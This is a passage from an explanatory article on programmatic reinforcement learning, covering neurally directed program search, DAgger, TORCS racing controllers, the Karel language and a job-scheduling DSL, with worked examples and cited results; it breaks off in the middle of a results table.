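# Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning through neurally guided program search

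## What is a programmatic policy, and why is it hard to find one?

Programmatic reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a short computer program, rather than the usual neural network, controls an agent. A person supplies a small programming language, and an algorithm searches it for a good program. Researchers have tried the approach on games, simulated cars and robots, traffic signals and scheduling problems. Much of this work builds on *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which Verma, Murali and colleagues wanted controllers that people can read and that proof software can check.

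In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward. At each time step, it observes its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings change, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to the action it takes.

CartPole, a standard beginner's test, has all of these parts. A cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide lists the four numbers in each observation as cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and pole angular velocity. According to the foundation's *Cart Pole* page, an episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the center, or 500 steps have passed (200 in an older version). Each step earns a reward of 1, so a perfect score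 is 500.

That score is the return, the total reward that a policy collects in an episode. Researchers usually discount rewards more the later they arrive. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the example of an agent that earns 1 at every step forever, whose return is 10 when γ = 0.9. Santana also notes that an observation may be incomplete, as when an agent in a building sees only what is in front of it. For that reason, Verma and colleagues let a policy depend on the whole history of observations and actions, not only on the latest observation.

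In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a function with very many adjustable weights. Training shifts all the weights at once in the direction that raises the expected return. This works because a slight change in a weight normally changes the network's behavior only slightly. In the doctoral thesis *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma (2021) describes the drawbacks of these networks: they are hard to interpret, hard to verify formally, and hard to equip with what people already know about the task, and their quality varies with the random starting weights.

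### Programs, grammars and sketches

A programmatic policy is a policy in the form of a program. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, print one for CartPole that has a single condition. With the names of the four observations written out, it reads:

```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity - 6.6*angle - 2.3*angular_velocity > 0
then push left
else push right
```

The program reaches the maximum score of 500, and a person can work out its actions by hand. If the pole leans 0.05 radians (about three degrees) to the right and every other input is zero, the sum is −0.16 − 0.33 = −0.49, and the program pushes right, which moves the cart back under the pole. If the pole leans equally far to the left, the sum is −0.16 + 0.33 = 0.17, and the program pushes left.

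The program architecture is the discrete structure: one conditional, with a weighted sum as its test, "left" on one side and "right" on the other. The parameters are the five numbers. An older program for the same task, found by Verma and colleagues' search, has a very different architecture. It adds up recent cart positions, subtracts the pole's latest angular velocity, and pushes left if the result is positive. Unlike the 2026 program, it uses memory and has no fitted constants. In 2018 the better of their two search variants averaged 183 on the version of CartPole that stops at 200, below the 195 that counts as solved.

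Both programs belong to a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose grammar and built-in functions determine which policies it can express. A grammar is a set of rewriting rules. In Hu and colleagues' language, a program E is either an action A or a statement of the form "if B then A else E", where B tests whether a weighted sum of the observations exceeds zero. Starting from E and applying the rules until no E is left gives a complete architecture whose weights have yet to be chosen. Verma and colleagues use a richer language, in which the function *peek* picks one reading from a sensor's history and *fold* combines a window of readings into one value, such as their sum.

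Even a small language allows far more programs than anyone could try, so Verma and colleagues add a sketch: a restricted grammar that tells the search what shape the policy should have. Write L(S) for the set of programs that a sketch S permits. The problem is then to find

$$e^* = \arg\max_{e \in L(S)} R(e), \qquad R(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_i\right]$$

The goal is to find the program e with the highest expected return R(e), averaged over randomness in the environment, among all programs the sketch permits.

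The main example in "Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning" is a simulated racing car. The researchers expected the car to drive well if it switched between a few PID controllers, but they did not know the right settings or when to switch. The sketch therefore specifies only this structure. A program is either a PID controller or "if B then E₁ else E₂", where B is built from comparisons of sensor readings.

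PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, call PID control by far the most common way of using feedback in engineering, and quote a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand industrial controllers in which 97% of the regulatory ones used it. Such a controller pushes a measured quantity toward a target. At each step it computes the error, meaning the target minus the measurement, and outputs

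$$c_1 P + c_2 I + c_3 D$$

P is the present error. I is the sum of past errors, so a small, persistent offset eventually produces a correction. D is the latest change in the error, and it damps the response to keep the controller from overshooting. The three constants are called gains.

One of the steering programs Verma and colleagues report is a single PID controller that aims to keep the car at zero distance from the center line of the track. Its proportional, integral and derivative gains are 0.97, 0.05 and 49.98, and the integral term sums the five latest readings. If the car was 0.10 off the line at the previous reading and is 0.08 off now, the proportional term is about −0.08 and the derivative term is about +1.0, so the damping is more than ten times as large as the correction toward the line. A reader who knows PID control can work this out from the program in a minute, but nobody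 could do the same with the network trained on that task, which had three layers of 600 units and some smaller ones.

### Why the search is hard

Finding a programmatic policy requires getting both the program's architecture and its parameters right, and the two call for different tools. The architecture is discrete, and the number of possible architectures grows rapidly with depth. In a grammar where either branch of a conditional can contain another conditional or end in one of two actions, there are 6 architectures at most one conditional deep, 38 at most two deep, 1,446 at most three deep, and about two million at most four deep. These counts don't include the choice of what each conditional tests. The parameters are continuous, and an architecture can't be evaluated fairly until they are roughly right, so each candidate requires its own numerical optimization.

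Small edits can also have large effects. Swapping "left" and "right" in the CartPole program makes the pole fall almost at once, and the score drops from 500 to near the minimum, which Verma and colleagues put at 8. No program lies halfway between the two versions, so a search has no slope to follow. Other edits, such as adding a branch whose condition never holds, don't change the return at all.

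Evaluating candidate programs also takes a lot of computation. No formula gives R(e), so the only way to estimate it is to run the program in simulation. Each program needs several runs because the starting positions are random. The older version of CartPole counts as solved at an average reward of 195 over 100 consecutive episodes, so checking one candidate to that standard can take 20,000 simulated steps. Local search, which tries small changes and keeps those that score better, uses these runs inefficiently. As Hu and colleagues note, it discards the recorded experience once it has scored a program, whereas gradient training learns from the individual steps.

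To measure how much guidance matters, Verma and colleagues ran a search without a neural network to guide it in the racing simulator TORCS, with a limit of twelve hours. On the easier of two tracks, the unguided search found a program that took 2 minutes 7 seconds per lap, while the guided search found one that took 1 minute 2 seconds. On the harder track, the unguided search found no program that could finish the race. These results cover one search procedure on two tracks, so they do not prove that every search needs a guide. Hu and colleagues now train programs without one, using gradient descent on a continuous stand-in for the program.

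### Imitating a network, or searching on return alone

The guide in that experiment was a neural oracle, a trained neural policy that one can query for its action in any situation. Methods for finding programs differ in whether they use one.

The first family of methods, which includes the 2018 method neurally directed program search, trains a network by deep reinforcement learning and then looks for a program that acts like it. The trained network, called the oracle, provides a better signal than the return does. The return is one number for a whole episode and does not show which decision was at fault, while the distance between the program's action and the oracle's action is available for every decision. Verma's thesis acknowledges two weaknesses of this approach. The search finds good programs only where deep reinforcement learning has already found a good network. A short program may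 also be unable to reproduce what the network does, and the return lost as a result is called the distillation gap.

The second family of methods uses only the return to guide the search. Some edit programs and test them, while others, such as Hu and colleagues' method, use gradients. These methods need no teacher, so they aren't limited by one, but they must search the irregular landscape directly.

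The obvious way to imitate an oracle is behavioral cloning, which records the oracle's action in each situation and trains the learner to reproduce it. But when the learner drives a car by itself, a small steering error takes it somewhere the oracle never went. The recordings have no example of what to do there, so the learner makes a larger error. The usual remedy for this problem appears in many of the methods for finding programs.

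*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how much a learner's mistakes can add to its cost. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits, and each of the episode's T steps costs at most 1, then the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. In some problems the excess does grow with the square of T. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that the mistake can spoil. With 500 steps and one error in a thousand, the bound is 250, which is half the maximum cost of the episode.

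Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects its examples where the learner actually goes:

1. Record the expert at work and fit a first policy to the recording.
2. Let that policy act, and note every situation it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, fit a new policy to the whole collection, and return to step 2.

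The procedure ends by selecting the policy that performs best on validation. In an optional variant, the expert makes some of the decisions during the early rounds, because the first policies may make mistakes that lead to situations later policies will never reach.

With enough rounds, the extra cost falls to about uTε, plus a constant. ε is the average error of the best-fitting policy on the situations reached in training, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, u is small. With u = 5, the extra cost in the example above is 2.5 instead of 250. If the expert cannot recover from a single mistake, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

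DAgger suits a neural oracle well because a network can label thousands of odd situations without tiring as a human expert would. The guarantee carries over to programs less easily. It assumes a well-behaved (strongly convex) measure of error and a learner that can find the best fit to the collected data, which is hard to do in a space of programs. The ε in the bound also depends on the best policy the learner can represent. If no program in the sketch comes close to the oracle, ε stays large however many rounds are run, and the distillation gap remains.

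### What the program is supposed to offer

When the search is over, the program drives the car and the network is no longer needed. Verma and colleagues describe this as replacing the network with readable source code, and distinguish it from methods that try to explain a network's decisions. Reading the program explains why the program acts as it does, but it does not explain how the network produced its actions, and a proof about the program does not apply to the network.

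The case for programmatic policies is that people can read them, software can check them against stated requirements, engineers can edit them, and they keep working in situations unlike those of training. Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, add that short programs may smooth out erratic behavior. They also point out that a language has to be rich enough to contain a good policy and simple enough to keep these advantages, and that very little theory exists on how to balance the two. The same conflict appears in practice in *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), where deeper programs make stronger policies but large ones are hard for people to understand. Its experiments stop at a depth of four.

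Readability is the claim researchers have most often accepted without testing. Verma and colleagues wrote in 2018 that experiments cannot easily demonstrate it, and offered their printed programs as examples. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) says that programs from three earlier methods are "intuitively" more interpretable than neural policies, and that this advantage depends on the choice of language. Hu and colleagues leave studies with human readers to future work. They also warn that people may trust a program too much because its syntax is readable, even when nobody has validated what it does.

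## How does neurally directed program search work?

Verma and colleagues built neurally directed program search (NDPS) in 2018 to find programs like the steering controller described above. It needs a simulated environment, a trained network that performs well there, and a sketch. The search starts from one program and keeps moving to a similar program that acts more like the network. It ends when the return stops rising.

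The main experiments use the practice mode of the racing simulator TORCS, in which the agent gets 29 sensor readings and sets the acceleration and steering at each time step. A full race is more complex, with up to 89 sensor readings, an optional camera picture, and decisions such as when to stop for fuel.

### From a trained network to a program

The network comes first. Verma and colleagues train it with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning algorithm for actions that vary continuously, such as steering. DDPG trains two networks side by side: one estimates the return that an action will lead to, and the other adjusts its actions to raise that estimate. Lap times come too seldom to learn from, so the car earns a reward at every time step. In the notation of *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, that reward is essentially

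$$V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|p|$$

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and p is the car's distance from the center line. The car gains reward for speed along the track, and loses some for moving sideways or driving away from the center.

The search begins once the network can drive. In the outline below, H is a collection of recorded situations, e is the current program and R is its return.

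```
H = situations from one lap by the network, with its actions
e = a starting program;  R = the return of e
repeat
    save e and R as e_old and R_old
    let e drive a lap; add its situations to H, with the network's actions
    E = programs similar in structure to e
    e = the program in E that is closest to the network on H
    R = the return of e
until R is no higher than R_old
output e_old
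```

Each situation in H is a history, the sensor readings up to some moment, and H pairs it with the action the network takes at that moment.

To find a starting program, NDPS generates many program templates, which are programs with blanks where the numbers go. According to Verma's thesis, it applies the sketch's grammar rules at random until a template is complete, then picks a random sensor for each place that needs one. This process favors short templates, but the result still depends heavily on chance. A template with one condition and two controllers, each reading one of the 29 sensors, has 29³ = 24,389 possible sensor choices. NDPS fits the numbers in each template so that the program's actions match the network's on H. It then uses the programs that best imitate the network to drive in the simulator, and starts from the one with the highest return.

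In each round of the loop, NDPS builds a set of neighbors of the current program. It replaces the program's numbers with blanks, deletes some of its parts and regrows them from the grammar, trying shorter versions first. A neighbor of a single PID controller might read a different sensor, or it might have a condition that switches between two controllers. NDPS fits the numbers in the neighbors and selects the program with the smallest total distance to the network:

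$$d(e_N, e) = \sum_{h \in H} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert$$

Here e_N(h) is the network's action for the history h, and e(h) is the program's action. In TORCS, the bars stand for straight-line distance.

The fitting uses Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model from the settings it has already tried, uses the model to predict which untried setting is most promising, tries it, and updates the model. This technique works best with few parameters, and a PID controller has only three gains.

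Verma and colleagues use the term "input augmentation" for the step that adds new situations to H. The idea comes from DAgger, and it is needed because H has to cover mistakes that a half-finished program makes but the network never does, such as steering toward a wall. Unlike DAgger, which tries to match the expert as closely as possible, NDPS uses the network only to guide a search for high return.

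This kind of correction can make a large difference. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, converted trained networks into ordered lists of if-then rules. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the networks scored about 221. Rule lists fitted only to the networks' own flights scored between −467 and −240 and almost never landed safely. More detailed lists agreed more with the networks on recorded flights but still failed to land safely. When Garrido-Merchán also fitted the lists to situations from their own flights, as DAgger does, the most detailed lists reached 155.

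### Why aim at the network instead of the return?

Although the goal is a high return, the search chooses each new program by its distance to a network. This is mainly because distance measures each decision separately, while return is a single number for the whole drive and varies irregularly between programs.

Distance also takes less computation. Once H exists, the software can run thousands of candidates on the same stored readings without driving a lap. Distance often changes smoothly as the parameters change. For a PID controller with a fixed target, the output on a stored history is a weighted sum of three known numbers, with the gains as weights. The total distance is then a convex function of the gains, so it has no false minima where a search could get stuck. This no longer holds when a condition has adjustable thresholds, because moving a threshold can abruptly switch a situation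 from one controller to the other. Return isn't smooth even for a single controller, because a slightly larger gain may send the car off the track at the third bend and lose the rest of the lap.

However, a program can be close to the network and still drive badly, a conflict that *S-REINFORCE* (2023) calls "objective mismatch". Suppose H holds 1,000 steering decisions. Program A steers 0.01 too far to the left every time, so its total distance is 10. Program B copies the network exactly except in one sharp bend, where it is off by 1 for five steps, so its total distance is 5. Program B is closer to the network but more likely to leave the track.

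A standard identity, which Garrido-Merchán uses, shows exactly when a disagreement matters. Write J for expected return, T for the network and S for the program, and assume that both always choose the same action in the same situation. Then

$$J(T) - J(S) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d_T(s)\, A_S(s, a_T(s))$$

The weight d_T(s) is the share of its time that the network spends in situation s, with later steps counting less. The advantage A_S(s, a_T(s)) is how much more return the agent would get from s by taking the network's action once and then following the program, compared with following the program throughout. It is zero when the network and the program choose the same action, and negative when the program's choice is better. When they disagree, the advantage depends on the return that follows from each action. The numerical difference between the two actions does not appear in the formula.

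Garrido-Merchán found disagreements of both kinds. In CartPole, a list of nine rules chose the same action as the network in about 90% of test situations but scored only about 210 out of 500, while the networks scored 489.8. Its coarse thresholds caused small errors that built up over a long episode. A list of about 34 rules scored 473.3.

In a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key and open a door, by contrast, programs improved while agreeing less with the networks they had imitated. Garrido-Merchán could calculate returns exactly in this world, and the networks were deliberately undertrained. An automatic editor started from programs that imitated these networks and kept only the changes that raised the return. After at most two edits, all 15 programs solved the task every time, and 14 had the best possible return. Their typical rate of disagreement with the networks had risen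 from 29.2% to 31.5%.

NDPS only partly guards against the mismatch. It uses return to choose the starting program and to decide whether to continue, but within each round it picks the next program by distance alone. If that program's return is no higher than the previous one's, the search ends, even if another neighbor would have had a higher return.

Besides imitation, another way to reduce trial runs in the environment is to test candidate policies in a learned model of it. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) learned such a model and then evolved formulas that earned a high return in it. On an industrial control benchmark, these formulas did significantly better than formulas fitted to a neural policy's actions. This approach needs an accurate model, while NDPS needs a good network and a driving simulator.

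### The racing sketch and one of its programs

In simplified notation, the TORCS sketch of switched PID controllers reads:

```
P = target - latest reading
I = sum of (target - reading) over the last five readings
D = previous reading - latest reading
C = c1*P + c2*I + c3*D
B = (c0 + a weighted sum of the latest sensor readings > 0),
    or "B and B", or "B or B"
E = C, or "if B then E else E"
```

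The target is the same at both steps, so it cancels out of D and leaves only the two readings. Limiting the sum to five readings is a common precaution in PID control that keeps old errors from building up indefinitely.

A complete driver has one program for steering and another for acceleration. NDPS found the following acceleration program on Aalborg, the harder of the two training tracks:

```
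if -0.001 < trackPos < 0.001
then 3.97*(0.44 - rpm) + 0.01*sum(0.44 - rpm) + 48.79*(previous rpm - rpm)
else 3.97*(0.40 - rpm) + 0.01*sum(0.40 - rpm) + 48.79*(previous rpm - rpm)
```

It uses two of the 29 sensors, rpm and trackPos. The competition manual *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (2013) defines rpm as the engine's rotations per minute, but the readings here are on a smaller scale, which Verma and colleagues take to run from 0 to 1. trackPos gives the car's position across the track. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2018), it is 0 on the center line, and values above 1 or below −1 mean that the car has left the track.

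Suppose the engine speed has held steady at 0.40 for the last five readings, and the car is within 0.001 of the center. The program then sets a target speed of 0.44. The current error is 0.04, the five errors add up to 0.20, and the last term is zero because the speed hasn't changed. The output is 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 0.161, so the car accelerates gently. If the car is farther from the center, the target is 0.40. The engine is already at that speed, so the output is 0.

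Now suppose that the last five readings are 0.39 four times and then 0.40. For the centered car, the present error is still 0.04 and contributes about 0.159. The five errors add up to 0.24 and contribute 0.002. The engine speed has just risen by 0.01, so the last term is 48.79 × (−0.01), or about −0.488. The total is about −0.327. The engine is below its target speed, but the program cuts the acceleration because the speed is climbing too fast. At a reading of 0.40, a rise of roughly 0.0033 in a single step is enough to bring the output to zero.

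The two branches have identical gains and differ only in their targets, so the first always outputs 0.161 more than the second. The program therefore amounts to a single PID controller with a target of 0.40, plus a small fixed increase in output when the car is centered. The car counts as centered only if it is within 0.001 of the center line, which is five millimeters on a track 10 meters wide. The program uses the second branch unless the car has settled almost exactly on the center line, as it might on a long straight.

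### What happens when a part is missing

In several tests, including the unguided search described earlier, Verma and colleagues removed a part of NDPS and ran the search again for up to twelve hours. The table gives average lap times over a three-lap race. "None" means the search found no program within twelve hours that could finish the race.

| Version | CG-Speedway-1 (easier) | Aalborg (harder) |
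|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without branching | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| No network to imitate | 2:07.09 | None |
| No input augmentation | None | None |
| No sketch | None | None |

Without the sketch, the search has to cover the entire policy language, and a program drawn at random from it has almost no chance of completing a lap. More surprisingly, the search failed even on the easier track when it had the sketch and the network but no input augmentation, so that it copied only the network's own lap. The search without a network did better on that track, where it found a slow program.

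Removing the conditions changed the lap time by only 0.04 seconds on the easier track, CG-Speedway-1. Verma and colleagues treat gaps of less than a second as no difference, because the car's starting position in the simulator can cause them. NDPS is supposed to choose the program with fewer conditions when two candidates are that close. Its published acceleration program for CG-Speedway-1 contains a condition anyway, presumably because the version without branching came from a separate search. That condition holds only within 0.0001 of the center line, a band ten times narrower than in the Aalborg program. On Aalborg, branching saved about six seconds, or 4% of the lap time. The good results on these tracks therefore come much more from PID control than from the switching that the sketch was designed to allow.

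The NDPS program was slower than the network on the tracks where both learned to drive. On the easier track, its laps took 13% longer and its average reward per time step was 3% lower. On Aalborg, its laps took 45% longer and its average reward was 23% lower. However, the programs steered more smoothly than the network and did better on unfamiliar tracks.

The 2018 experiments were small. According to *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, their results rest on three models. A year later, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) reported a larger test of NDPS, with 25 random seeds per track. On Aalborg, the median time for the best lap of a race was 163.25 seconds, or about 2:43, close to the 2018 figure. But 40% of the runs there ended in a crash, a problem not visible in the 2018 lap times. The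 crash rates were 68% on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine-2.

### Simpler control tasks

The appendix to the 2018 paper covers CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar, three standard tasks with few sensors and only two or three possible actions. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-part arm up to a certain height, and in MountainCar it rocks an underpowered car back and forth until it can climb a hill. Verma and colleagues trained the networks for these tasks with a variant of deep Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. They also compared Bayesian optimization with another method of fitting the programs' numerical parameters.

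The alternative uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, software that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. For each recorded situation, NDPS adds the condition that the program's output must match the network's to within a fixed error. Because the network is imperfect and a short program usually can't meet every condition, each condition has a weight. The solver looks for numbers that maximize the total weight of the conditions met.

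| Average return | Acrobot | CartPole | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | −63.17 | 197.53 | −84.73 |
| NDPS with SMT solver | −84.16 | 183.15 | −108.06 |
| NDPS with Bayesian optimization | −127.21 | 143.21 | −143.86 |
| Score that counts as solved | none set | 195 | −110 |

The solver outperformed Bayesian optimization on all three tasks, and the search solved MountainCar only when it used the solver. When a program can output only two or three different actions, small changes to its numbers often leave every action unchanged, so Bayesian optimization needs more recorded situations and gets stuck more easily in poor solutions. However, the solver doesn't scale to continuous actions such as steering, so Verma and colleagues could not use it in TORCS.

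This comparison also makes it harder to judge the programs by their scores, because a low score may come from the search even when the language contains a much better program. In each task, both versions used the same language and imitated the same kind of network. In CartPole, changing only how the numbers were fitted changed the score by 40 points, nearly three times the gap between the better program and the network.

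### What the search depends on

Verma and colleagues report that NDPS is "quite sensitive" to its starting program, though they give no figures for how much the results vary. This happens because each round considers only programs similar to the current one, and the search stops the first time the return fails to rise. If the starting program reads the wrong sensor, the search can recover only if it tries a replacement that also brings the program closer to the network. Choosing the starting program from a pool by its actual return in the simulator reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

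The network causes more trouble. In the 2019 test, the NDPS programs had the same crash rates as the networks on all five tracks where they trained, from 24% on the easiest to 92% on Alpine-2, and they were slower. Finding a network that can drive at all depends partly on luck. In the experiments for *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, only 13 of 30 DDPG networks learned to complete laps of the easier track, and only 4 of 15 did so on Aalborg. Those networks trained with a modified reward that favors slower driving, so the figures don't carry over directly to the 2018 experiments, but they show how often a run can end without a usable teacher.

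NDPS also needs symbolic inputs, which are sensor readings that already measure something a person can name, such as engine speed or distance from the center line. All of the 2018 experiments provide them, and Verma and colleagues leave camera images to future work. A neural network can learn to estimate the car's position from pixels, but the TORCS sketch has no function for this, and NDPS cannot add one.

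## How does the choice of language decide which programs can be found?

A search can only find programs that its language can express. Adding functions to the language lets the search find a wider range of policies, but also gives it more programs to search through. For that reason, *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of methods for generating programs, describes a small, specialized language as the most fundamental way to make the search manageable.

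### How fast the number of programs grows

The earlier counts of architectures left out what each conditional tests. To include it, take a language of the same form, where a program E is an action or "if test then E else E", with five actions and five tests. Let N(d) be the number of programs whose conditionals nest at most d deep. Without conditionals there are only the five actions, so N(0) = 5. Any other program consists of one of the five tests and two smaller programs, which gives

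$$N(d) = 5 + 5\,N(d-1)^2$$

The number of possible programs rises from 130 at a maximum depth of 1 to 84,505 at depth 2 and about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ at depth 3. It grows even faster in a larger language. Adding a sixth test to the language would multiply the depth-3 count by about 3.5, because a full program of that depth has seven places for a test.

*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an exhaustive search on a laptop that tested about two million programs in 20 minutes, averaged over 14 simulated games. At that speed, trying every program up to depth two would take less than a minute, depth three about eight months, and depth four more than 100 billion years.

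Many of these programs are duplicates. Software that builds programs from examples can spot them by comparing outputs on those examples. A policy has no fixed list of inputs, because its actions affect what it observes next, so Gumin and colleagues ban wasteful forms in advance. For instance, they ban "if not B then A else C" because "if B then C else A" does the same thing. They also ban a few non-duplicate forms that rarely help, which makes the language slightly less expressive.

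Two such bans would shrink the five-action language without removing any behavior. One forbids conditionals with two identical branches, and the other forbids tests that repeat one made higher up in the same branch. Together they would cut the number of programs at depth two from 84,505 to 35,705, and at depth three from 35.7 billion to 1.39 billion, reducing the eight-month search to about ten days.

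### The Karel language

Karel, a robot programming language from 1981, is the standard test language in this field. Its robot moves around a grid with walls and handles objects called markers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, print the full grammar, which has these parts:

```
actions:      move, turnLeft, turnRight, pickMarker, putMarker
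perceptions:  frontIsClear, leftIsClear, rightIsClear,
              markersPresent, noMarkersPresent
control:      WHILE, REPEAT (0 to 19 times), IF, IF-ELSE
```

A condition is one perception or its negation. The robot can tell whether there is a wall directly in front of it, to its left or to its right, and whether its own cell holds a marker. These are four yes-or-no facts, so it can distinguish only 16 situations. The language has no variables, and no function for the robot's position, its direction, the number of markers in a cell, or anything two cells away.

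In the DoorKey task, the robot must pick up a marker in the left room of a small map, which opens a door to the right room, and then put a marker down on the one that lies there. A simple attempt at the first half might be:

```
WHILE noMarkersPresent
    IF frontIsClear
        move
    ELSE
        turnLeft
pickMarker
```

The robot walks straight ahead to a wall and then follows the walls around the room. The left room has 18 cells, and the robot will find the key if it lies in one of the 14 along the walls. It will usually miss a key in the four inner cells and keep circling until time runs out. The program needs no variable to record that the robot has the key, because any line after *pickMarker* runs only once the robot has picked up the key.

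A CartPole program runs from the top at every time step and returns one action, whereas a Karel program runs once and issues many actions, so it needs loops. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) chose the Karel language for that reason in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*. They point out that a decision tree cannot express repetition by itself, that state machines can grow quadratically with the number of states, and that the programs of Verma and colleagues depend on templates that someone has to design for each task.

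Loops also make the space of programs larger. According to Liu and colleagues, search time grows exponentially with the complexity of the language, and earlier methods needed tens of millions of program runs to solve Karel tasks. They used a large language model to write the first candidates. The model's training data contained far more Python than Karel. When the model wrote each program in Python and software translated it into Karel, more of the programs ran and their average return was higher.

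### What people build into a language

The functions in a language add human knowledge to the solution, as the PID controllers did in the racing sketch. Karel's *frontIsClear* already checks for a wall ahead, so the search doesn't need to find code for detecting walls.

Gumin and colleagues designed one language for all 14 of their games. Its main sensor measures how far a ray travels in a given direction before it hits something. Another function, *maxDirection*, returns the direction that scores highest on a given formula, so one short expression can send a character toward the most open space. The language has no memory or route planning, yet the search found a program that steers around obstacles to a goal. The program combines how open each direction is with how well it points toward the goal. It can get out of narrow dead ends but may get stuck in wide ones.

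A comparison with neural networks shows the benefits and drawbacks of this design. Gumin and colleagues trained the networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored every policy by its worst result over several random levels. In a dodgeball game, a player must pick up a ball, throw it and hit a moving target before earning any reward. The best network scored 0, while a program found by exhaustive search scored 12. The language already has names for the ball and the target, so even random programs tend to involve them.

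In a game called ButtonCats, by contrast, the best network scored 157 and the best program 24. Both found the same tactic of circling a button and pressing it repeatedly, but programs in this language cannot press it as fast as the network can. The language also contains only one number, 2.5, so programs cannot fine-tune a distance or a delay. Gumin and colleagues left out adjustable numbers to keep the search small, and say they found no efficient way to add them.

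The choice of language also affects which search methods will work. A very restrictive language widens the gap between a neural network and the program distilled from it, but it can still work when the search scores programs only by their return.

### How large an optimal program has to be

Shabadi and colleagues prove that a simple language contains an optimal policy for every environment in one family. The environments are deterministic square maps made up of convex regions. Each region allows movement only in certain directions, such as up, right and anything in between. The agent must get from a fixed starting point to a target region in as few moves as possible, where a move is a straight line within one region.

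A policy with one action per region can't always follow the shortest route. In one example, that route crosses the same triangle twice, going right the first time and left the second. Programs in the language are therefore a series of loops of the form "do P until the agent reaches edge e". The rules in P specify which stretch of border to aim for from each edge, which one to try if the agent can't reach it, and which end to stay close to. A few such rules can guide an agent around a long spiral, and a later loop can use different rules for the same region.

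If the target is reachable, the language contains an optimal program whose size is at most proportional to n⁴, where n is the number of regions. The proof counts instructions. A map with n regions has at most n² edges, so the program needs at most n² loops, and the m-th loop needs at most 12m instructions. The total is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{n^2} 12m \approx 6n^4$$

This bound treats every coordinate as taking the same amount of space, however many digits it has. Shabadi and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and bound the digits separately. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the program size needed, and in practice programs were much smaller. Between a map with 14 regions and one with 668, program size grew by a factor of 34, from 20,847 to 706,836 bytes, whereas n⁴ grows by a factor of about five million.

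Even so, on all 15 maps with reported sizes, the program took up more space than the map. A policy with 700 kilobytes of instructions is neither short nor readable. Whether much smaller programs could do nearly as well is still unknown. The method computes its program from a complete map, so it doesn't address how an agent could learn such a program. It also doesn't extend easily to three dimensions, where no algorithm can decide for every such map whether the target is reachable.

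### A language for job scheduling

*Scheduling That Speaks* (May 2026) applies a purpose-built language, DSL-S, to the job shop problem. A factory has a set of jobs, each a fixed sequence of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for a known time. The goal is to finish the last operation as early as possible.

Conditions in DSL-S take the same form as the one in the 2026 CartPole program, but the inputs are five summary numbers. The actions are five dispatching rules that factories already use to decide which job goes next.

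| Input | What it measures | Rule | Which job goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| LD | Relative gap between the most and least loaded machines | FIFO | The one that arrived first |
| AM | Share of machines that are free | SPT | The one with the shortest next operation |
| AO | Share of operations that are available | MOR | The one with the most operations left |
| JD | Relative gap between the longest and shortest remaining jobs | MWR | The one with the most work time left |
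| ST | Relative gap between the longest and shortest unscheduled operations | LOR | The one with the fewest operations left |

One of the resulting programs reads:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0
then MWR
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0
then LOR
else SPT
```

Suppose LD is 0.3, AM is 0.5, AO is 0.1, JD is 0.4 and ST is 0.9. The first sum is about −1.06 and the second about 0.31, so the program picks the job with the fewest operations left. If JD rises to 0.6, the second sum falls to about −0.09, and the program switches to the job with the shortest next operation.

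The search makes random changes to the program's structure, fits the weights of each new version by Bayesian optimization, and keeps the best version. It uses no neural network. The table shows results on three sets of standard problems, as the percentage by which a schedule takes longer than the best known one.

| Method | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 50 jobs, 20 machines | 100 jobs, 20 machines |
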